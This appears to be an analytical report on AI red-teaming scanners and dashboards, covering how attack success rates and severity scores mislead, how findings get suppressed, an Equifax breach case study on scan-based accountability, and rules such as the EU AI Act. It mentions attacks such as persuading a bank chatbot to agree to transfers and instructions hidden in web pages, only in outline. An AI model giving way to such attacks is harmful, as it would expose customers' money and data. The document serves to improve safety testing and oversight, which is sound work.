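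A risk matrix might set the boundary between medium and high likelihood at 10% and class any loss from £1,000 to £100,000 as "serious". An attack on a bank's chatbot that succeeds 11% of the time and costs £1,100 per success would be rated high and serious, which makes it red. An attack that succeeds 9% of the time and costs £90,000 per success would be rated medium and serious, which makes it amber. The expected loss per attempt is £121 for the red attack and £8,100 for the amber one. If attackers try both equally often, a team that deals with red items first will postpone a problem that is about 67 times as costly.

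Dashboards make such errors likely when their severity levels measure the wrong thing. Dreadnode's judge mainly scores how fully the target complied, so full compliance with a mildly harmful request could outrank partial help with a dangerous one. Dreadnode acknowledges that a finding can be more dangerous than its low score suggests, and that the same score might be critical for a medical adviser and medium for a creative writing tool. Users can change the severity by hand, but only after reading the finding.

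Mend plots each vulnerability's attack success rate (ASR) against a risk score. The score already takes the ASR into account, so the frequency of a common but minor problem counts twice. The score also reflects the number of successful exploits, as Palo Alto Networks' does. Neither company gives its exact formula. If they use the raw count, a team that doubles its testing will find more successful exploits and get a worse score for the same system.

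A low rate in one category may also mean that testers did little testing there. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the kind of risk named in a red team's instructions altered the harms testers found by about as much as switching to another model did. A low rate may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model. Before moving people away from a category marked green, a manager could have someone rewrite the instructions and test again, which takes little effort.

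Dashboards can help with decisions about risk if they show what nobody has tested. Mend labels some framework items "not tested", and Dreadnode suggests using its compliance data to plan further tests of missing categories. But these dashboards can only show gaps in testing that the framework covers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field has focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models, while red teaming in the broader sense questions whether a whole plan will work. For example, a dashboard would not show that a bank never asked whether its chatbot should be allowed to move money.

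Ren and colleagues' interviews show how red-teaming can be reduced to working through a checklist. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people split up a similar list, and one said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. A dashboard for that work could show complete coverage even if no one had tested whether the chatbot gave harmful advice in ordinary language.

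Many practitioners may be less impressed by automated tools than a manager who sees only the charts. Of the 15 red teamers in the main set of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automation but had decided not to rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Even so, Ren and colleagues think such tools could help red teamers get their findings taken seriously. Red teams were often small and junior, and on one government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. A reproducible log of successful attacks could be more persuasive to those engineers than a junior tester's opinion.

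### What to do with a finding

A team that confirms a finding can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict what the system can do, accept the risk, or suppress the finding. The attack success rate (ASR) makes some of these options look better than they are.

Only someone who can alter the model can retrain it. Dreadnode lets users export successful attacks as training data. Retraining on those attacks should lower the attack success rate on them, whether or not the model can resist new ones.

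Filtering is quicker and works on a model that someone else owns. Palo Alto Networks suggests settings for runtime security policies after presenting its red-teaming results. A strict filter can lower the attack success rate (ASR) but also block customers' harmless questions, which the ASR doesn't count.

Restricting what a system can do may reduce risk more than other repairs while lowering the attack success rate (ASR) less. If a bank stops its chatbot from making transfers, an attacker may still persuade it to agree to one. A judge that reads only the reply will count this as a successful attack, although no money can move. A manager with an ASR target would therefore have little reason to choose this repair. Feffer and colleagues found that published work rarely mentioned some of the alternatives to further training, including monitoring inputs and outputs and refusing to deploy a model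 in certain situations.

**Accepting** a risk means that a named person records a decision to leave a known flaw unfixed. This can be sensible, since a flaw that makes a chatbot write a rude poem on request may not justify a month of work. But the flaw remains, so it should still count toward the ASR.

Suppressing a finding removes it from view. This is appropriate for false positives, and alert fatigue would get worse without it, but it becomes a problem when a team uses the same button for accepted risks. In the example with 25 suppressed successes, lowering the ASR from 5% to 1.9% would be fair if the judge had made 25 mistakes, but the correct figure would still be 5% if all 25 were real flaws that the company had decided to accept.

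Even honest corrections can make a score less accurate. Suppose that 10 of the 40 apparent successes were false alarms and that the judge missed 15 real successes among the 760 attacks it marked as unsuccessful. The true rate is 45 out of 800, or 5.6%. A reviewer who checks only the 40 will remove the false alarms and lower the ASR from 5% to 3.8%, which is further from the true rate. Reviewers are likely to do this because the apparent successes are what they have been asked to explain.

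Vendors keep different records of these changes. Palo Alto Networks preserves the original verdict, and its exports show who changed it and when. It also uses corrections as feedback for the judge in later scans of the same target, so a mistaken correction could affect future results. Mend asks for a reason before it suppresses a finding. Dreadnode makes giving a reason optional. It says that its executive dashboard "always reflects the expert-reviewed state", but this is true only of findings that an expert has reviewed.

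A manager could avoid much of the confusion by asking for the counts behind the percentage (1,000 attacks, 200 errors and 40 apparent successes) and asking how many of those successes the team has dismissed as false alarms, fixed or accepted.

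## Who is accountable when a system passed its scan and then failed?

If a chatbot leaks customer data after a clean scan, the manager who approved the launch can point to the report, and the scanner's maker can point to the settings somebody else chose. The best-documented case involves ordinary software. In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus. Equifax had scanned for the flaw they used and found nothing. As Kabanov and Madnick note in *A Systematic Study of the Control Failures in the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), people can't opt out of having Equifax collect their credit histories.

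### The scan that found nothing

On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, free software many companies use to build web applications. The flaw let outsiders run commands on a company's server. It had the highest possible severity score, and instructions for exploiting it were already online. The fullest account of Equifax's response is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*.

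The next day Equifax's security team emailed the warning to more than 400 employees and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. Only one replied, an employee in Spain checking that his office's two versions of Struts were safe. Those versions didn't have the new flaw, but they were so old that they had others. The developer who knew that Equifax's online dispute portal ran on Struts wasn't on the mailing list. A senior manager above that developer got the email but didn't forward it.

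On 10 March, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the portal's vulnerable server, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office that SecureWorld quotes. They got in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data at that point. Equifax's 48-hour deadline for the fix hadn't yet passed.

On 14 March Equifax installed rules to block attempts to exploit the flaw, and these stopped a significant number of attempts the same day. On 15 March the security team used more than one commercial product to scan for systems that still had the flaw, but none of the products found the portal.

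Nobody then checked whether the portal's owner had installed the fix. The security team discussed the flaw at its monthly meeting on 16 March, but unfixed items didn't carry over from one month's slides to the next. The April slides mentioned Struts without any instruction to upgrade, and the July slides didn't mention it. None of the senior security managers whom Senate investigators interviewed could recall attending the March meeting.

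The theft began on 13 May, 59 days after the clean scan, and lasted 78 days. Equifax couldn't inspect encrypted traffic to the portal because a security certificate had expired the previous November. When staff replaced it on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately and took the portal offline the next day. Equifax fixed the flaw in August.

An effective scan on 15 March would have come too late to prevent the first intrusion, but it would have left Equifax almost two months to fix the portal before anyone took data. That would probably have been enough time to prevent the theft, unless the first intruders had already left themselves another way in.

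### Why it missed the flaw

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Equifax ran its scanner repeatedly but "did not search at the appropriate network levels". The company had no complete inventory of its software, so the security team didn't know where to scan for Struts. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, likewise blamed a scanner that wasn't configured to check everywhere the software might be.

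A scanner can miss a flaw like this while working as its maker intended. Rapid7's *Apache Struts Vulnerability (CVE-2017-5638) Protection* (2017) describes the checks in Rapid7's own scanner, which was not the one Equifax used that day. The first check, released on 9 March, tested only the top-level address of each website. A day later Rapid7 added a second check for pages with the usual Struts ending, ".action", if the scanner's web crawler had found them. By 15 March it was telling customers they might have to direct the scanner to specific paths. Someone who ran only the first check could have got a clean result from a site with a vulnerable page one level down.

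Using several tools gave Equifax less protection than it might seem. Suppose that a scanner finds a flaw 80% of the time if someone points it at the right server, and that there is a 10% chance that the server is missing from the list of targets. The chance that one scanner misses the flaw is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%

If three scanners share the list but otherwise make independent errors, the chance that all three miss it is:

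0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 10.7%

Even a hundred scanners would miss the vulnerability 10% of the time. If all three scanners have missed it, the chance that the list was the cause is about 93%. After the second or third clean scan, the security team would have learned more by spending an afternoon finding out which applications used Struts than by running another scan.

The other two credit bureaus show that ordinary companies in the same business could find the Struts flaw with scanners. TransUnion and Experian both kept inventories of their software. TransUnion began installing the fix within days. Experian hired a security firm to run targeted scans for the flaw, found a vulnerable server and took it offline. Investigators found no sign that anyone had tried to exploit the flaw at either company, so the comparison can't show that their defences would have held.

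### "The protocol was followed"

Richard Smith stepped down as Equifax's chief executive on 25 September and testified before Congress eight days later. In *Prepared Testimony of Richard F Smith*, Smith (2017) attributed the breach to "both human error and technology failures" and wrote that as chief executive he was "ultimately responsible for what happened on my watch".

International Business Times reported that, under questioning, Smith blamed one unnamed individual, who should have told the right team to install the fix and didn't. The technology failure was the scanner, though Smith conceded that its operator might have configured it wrongly and said lawyers were still investigating. Yet he also said "the protocol was followed", because the security team had sent the warning and run the scan a few days later, as it normally did.

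Both statements can be true. Equifax's protocol required people to send an email and run a scan, and they did. It didn't require anyone to confirm that the email had reached the owner of every affected system, or that the scan had covered them all. Krebs on Security (2017), a news site on computer crime, objected that Smith was presenting the breach as the kind of failure that could happen to anyone, even though Equifax had left a flaw open for months when it should have known that attackers were exploiting it from the start.

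Investigators put most of the blame on the company. In December 2018 the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee called the breach entirely preventable in *The Equifax Data Breach*. Equifax's own auditors had reported in 2015 that more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities were over 90 days overdue for repair. Over 1,000 of these were rated medium or worse and were on externally facing systems. The auditors also reported the missing inventory and described the repair process as an "honor system", in which the technology team said it had installed a fix and the security team ran a scan. If the scan found nothing, the security team assumed either that the fix had worked or that the flaw had never been there. Equifax never did a follow-up audit.

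Equifax's reliance on the clean scan of 15 March was part of a pattern. For at least two years, the company had treated a scan that found nothing as proof that vulnerabilities were fixed, and its auditors had told it that this was a weak control.

Kabanov and Madnick go further and argue against looking for a single culprit. They use a method from accident research to examine what controls existed and why each one failed. They identify seven hazards, including the unpatched software, the lack of a filter that could have blocked the malicious request, passwords stored in plain text, and databases that the attackers could reach from the portal. If any of several controls had worked, the attackers would have stolen less or nothing.

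Examining every failure that contributed to a breach is a better guide to preventing the next one than blaming whoever failed to forward an email. But when seven things have gone wrong, each person involved can point to the other six failures, so somebody still has to be responsible for each control.

### Who was responsible for what

The table separates the roles that Smith's account ran together. The last column is an inference from the Equifax case to AI scanning.

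| Role | At Equifax | What to ask about an AI scan |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the scanner | Investigators blamed the way Equifax used the tool | Has the maker published what the scanner tests and how often it misses? |
| Person who configured the scan | The scan didn't cover the vulnerable part of the portal | Did the scan reach the whole product, including its documents and tools? |
| Owner of the system | The portal's developer never received the warning | Does the owner know which model and data the product uses, and when they change? |
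| Executive who accepts the risk | Senior managers left the problems from the 2015 audit unresolved | Who agreed to launch with these flaws and these untested areas? |
| Assessor | Internal auditors found the main weaknesses but never returned to check | Did the assessor test anything, or only read the scan report? |

Which of the first two rows applies depends on what the maker tells its customers. Rapid7 warned users that they might need to specify paths, so a customer who ignored that warning would have little cause for complaint. A maker that knew its check covered only top-level addresses but sold it as a test for the flaw would deserve much of the blame. Most AI scanners are closer to the second case than they should be, because their makers rarely publish recall figures.

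It would be unfair to put much of the blame on the person who configured the scan at Equifax. Nobody can scan a server they don't know about, and the inventory was a job for people with far more authority. The chief information officer, who ran the department that installed fixes, described patching to the Senate investigators as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him. He wasn't wrong to delegate it, but a lapse at that level exposed the data of nearly half the country, and only someone near the top could have paid for a complete inventory or insisted on a second audit.

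Nobody at Equifax formally accepted the risk of the Struts flaw, because nobody knew it was there. Managers did, however, accept without writing it down that they couldn't tell where their software was installed. Many AI products probably launch with similar unrecorded gaps in knowledge. For example, a bank executive may accept the risk of four flaws that a scan found in a chatbot without being told that the scan never tried uploading a document.

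The owner of an AI system may not control its most important part, the model. A bank can't inspect how its supplier trained a new model, but its contract can require the supplier to report model changes, and the bank can scan again after each one. The supplier can't test the bank's own documents and tools. It seems reasonable to hold each of them responsible for what it alone can check.

### Proof of care, or a shield

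There is a decent argument that a breached company's scan records should count in its favour. No scanner finds everything, so a rule that punished every miss would punish careful companies along with careless ones. Regulators generally don't demand perfection. The FTC (2019) alleged that Equifax had failed to take "reasonable steps", which is different from failing to prevent a theft. Companies would also have less reason to scan if a clean result never counted for anything.

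Several people at Equifax defended their own conduct. The manager responsible for blocking attacks told Senate investigators that the response was "not only defensible but justifiable". The chief information officer didn't think the company could have done anything differently. They had some grounds for this view, since the security team had sent a warning within a day, blocked many attacks and searched for the flaw with several tools.

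The opposing view is that a scan record mostly protects the people who commissioned it. A company can answer "did you run the scan?" instead of the much harder question, "did you know whether this system was safe?" Automation bias makes this worse, because people who trust a tool too much sincerely believe they have been careful. When Smith told Congress that the protocol was followed, the scan was part of his defence, even though it was the step that had failed.

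Scan records differ greatly in what they prove, and neither view accounts for this. A dated page with the result "0 vulnerabilities" shows only that somebody ran a tool. A record is evidence of care if it lists the targets, compares them with an inventory, gives the settings and the version of the checks, and names the person who followed up the gaps, because a careless company couldn't easily produce such a record. Equifax could have produced the first kind of record for 15 March but not the second, because it had no inventory to compare the targets with.

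If companies' own records are used to hold them to account, lawyers may advise them to test less, or to keep less of what they find. The most damaging evidence against Equifax was its own 2015 audit. Without it, the Senate would have had no list of 8,500 overdue repairs to quote. Equifax's chat system was set not to save messages, and the company didn't change that until 15 September 2017, about seven weeks after it discovered the attack. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations says that its record of events is incomplete as a result.

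One remedy is to treat a missing record at least as harshly as a bad one. If a company deployed a chatbot that could read customer accounts and has no record of testing it, a regulator could presume that the company took no care. A company that recorded many failures and the repair for each should then be in a stronger position than one with no record.

### What the settlement changed

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and 50 states and territories. The FTC lists $300 million for a consumer fund, $175 million for the states and territories, and $100 million in civil penalties to the CFPB. Equifax would add up to $125 million if the fund ran short, for a maximum of $700 million. The CFPB says a federal court approved its part of the settlement.

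The minimum settlement equals 17% of Equifax's 2017 revenue, or about $3.90 for each person affected. Equifax's share price had earlier fallen by as much as 34%, cutting the company's value by almost $6 billion, about ten times the minimum settlement. Equifax had to make all the payments, and the settlement imposed no obligations on the scanner's maker or the employee whom Smith had blamed.

The order requires Equifax's board, or a committee of it, to certify every year that the company has complied. It also requires an outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or reject, to examine the company's security programme every two years. The assessor must do independent sampling, interview employees, review documents and state the evidence for each conclusion.

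These terms deal directly with the honor system. The March scans depended on Equifax's list of targets. An assessor who picks 30 servers at random and checks whether each has its fixes avoids that dependence if the sample comes from an independent source, such as network traffic. A sample drawn from the company's own inventory will leave out any servers missing from that inventory.

### When a test becomes a requirement

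Other industries have required tests or audits for years, and the results suggest that making AI scanning compulsory may not fix it.

Shops that take card payments online have to meet the card industry's security standard, and many need regular scans from an approved company. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how strict those scans were. They built a fake online shop to which they could add any of 35 vulnerabilities covered by the standard, then paid to have it certified. None of the six scanners they tested fully complied with the industry's scanning guidelines, and shops with major vulnerabilities got certificates.

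The researchers then ran their own lightweight scanner on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made the site fail. Some of these sites may have changed since their last scan or never had one, so the figure doesn't measure how much the approved scanners miss. The experiment with the fake shop is better evidence of that, since the researchers knew exactly which flaws were there.

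This result is unsurprising because a shop that needs a certificate chooses who provides it. A scanner that reports more flaws makes its customer spend more time and money, and may lose that customer to a more lenient competitor. Shoppers would benefit from a stricter scan, but they don't choose the scanner.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law also requires for job applicants.

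The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits also reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of discrimination. Most of the tools may have been fair, or employers that got bad results may have avoided publishing them by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply. Published AI scan reports could easily be skewed in the same way if companies had to publish them but could choose which products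 to scan.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditing spread through public life partly because it gives comfort, whether or not it detects much. Auditors often can't examine the activity itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. When an audit fails to catch something, people usually demand more audits, and few ask whether auditing works.

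Power's argument fits part of the Equifax case. The honor system was a control that looked adequate on paper, and part of the remedy was an annual certificate from the board, which is close to ritual. But the 2015 audit doesn't fit, because it was accurate. It found that the inventory was missing and the checks were weak two years before the breach, and the company's managers failed to act on it. Even a rigorous audit can achieve nothing if nobody with a budget has to respond.

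### What the law requires for AI

The European Union's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty for developers to attack their own models. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing.

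The Act doesn't set a minimum recall for the tests or a maximum attack success rate for the model. That is probably wise, because both numbers change easily with the method of counting. But compliance then depends largely on what counts as "state of the art". A developer that ran a fixed list of old prompts and filed the log would have documented some adversarial testing. To challenge it, a regulator would have to argue that better methods were available.

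The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more demanding. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to rigorous evaluations that measure what they are supposed to and that others could reproduce. They also commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for evaluators and can't find any. Many developers could end up using the second exception while skilled testers are scarce.

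This duty applies only to the model's developer. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model doesn't take on the duty just by adding instructions and a connection to customer accounts, although other parts of the Act cover high-risk uses such as credit scoring.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. Bills in Congress that would introduce evaluations of advanced models were still proposals in early December 2026.

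### Who owns the scanner

In 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes a popular AI red-teaming scanner. Developers use the scanner to test products built on models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI therefore has a stake in the results, unlike an independent scanner company.

Ownership by a model company can affect a scanner's results even if nobody cheats, because someone has to decide which attacks to add next, how severe a borderline reply is, and which failures to investigate first. Engineers who know OpenAI's models best may write attacks that suit those models, which could make them look worse as easily as better. But a company that builds models also sees new attacks early and can afford to maintain a good scanner. Promptfoo's core tool is also open source, so outsiders can read its attacks and scoring rules, which isn't possible with many independent commercial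 products.

The scanning companies in the payment-card study didn't belong to the shops they certified, but they still issued certificates to shops with serious flaws. Being paid and chosen by the customer may distort results as much as being owned by a supplier. The FTC's power to reject Equifax's assessor partly addresses this, and card companies or AI regulators could go further by assigning assessors themselves.

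A buyer worried about bias can test for it by running Promptfoo and an unrelated scanner on several models with known weaknesses. If Promptfoo favours its owner, it should miss more of the weaknesses in the owner's models than the other scanner does.

### Minimum standards and signatures that expire

Regulators could require evidence of a scanner's minimum recall before anyone relies on it for compliance. An independent laboratory would build secret test systems with known flaws and count how many flaws each scanner reported. A perfect score on 29 independent examples would show at least 90% recall with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If the laboratory allows one miss, it needs 46 examples.

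Each kind of flaw needs its own set of examples, and they have to be different enough to count as independent. Thirty rewordings of one jailbreak wouldn't qualify. The laboratory would also have to replace its examples regularly, or makers would tune their scanners to them. Planted flaws can also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, as NIST found with code. A pass would therefore support only a narrow claim, such as "finds at least 90% of instructions hidden in web pages, of the types known in 2026", though buyers of AI scanners can rarely get even that today.

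A minimum standard wouldn't have prevented the Equifax breach, because the company's scanner might well have met it. A better remedy for failures of that kind is to require a signed risk acceptance that expires. It would name the flaw or untested area, the person who accepted the risk, the reason, and the expiry date. It could also expire early if something important changed, such as the model behind a chatbot. Once it expired, the company would have to fix the problem, restrict the system or find someone willing to sign again.

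The signature makes the most difference for things that nobody has tested. A senior manager at Equifax asked in March 2017 to sign the statement "We don't know which of our applications use Struts" might have been uncomfortable enough to pay for an inventory instead. The expiry date deals with a problem in Equifax's monthly slides, where an unfixed flaw could disappear just because a new month had started.

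Signing off on risks can also become a formality. If Equifax had required a new signature every 90 days for each of its 8,500 overdue vulnerabilities, someone would have had to sign about 94 a day, too many to read. Limiting the rule to the thousand or so more serious, external-facing vulnerabilities would have reduced this to about 11 a day, which is still too many for one executive to think about. A company with such a backlog could instead accept risks in groups, with one owner and one repair plan for each group, and limit how many groups can be open at once. Once it reached the limit, it would have to fix an old risk before accepting a new one.
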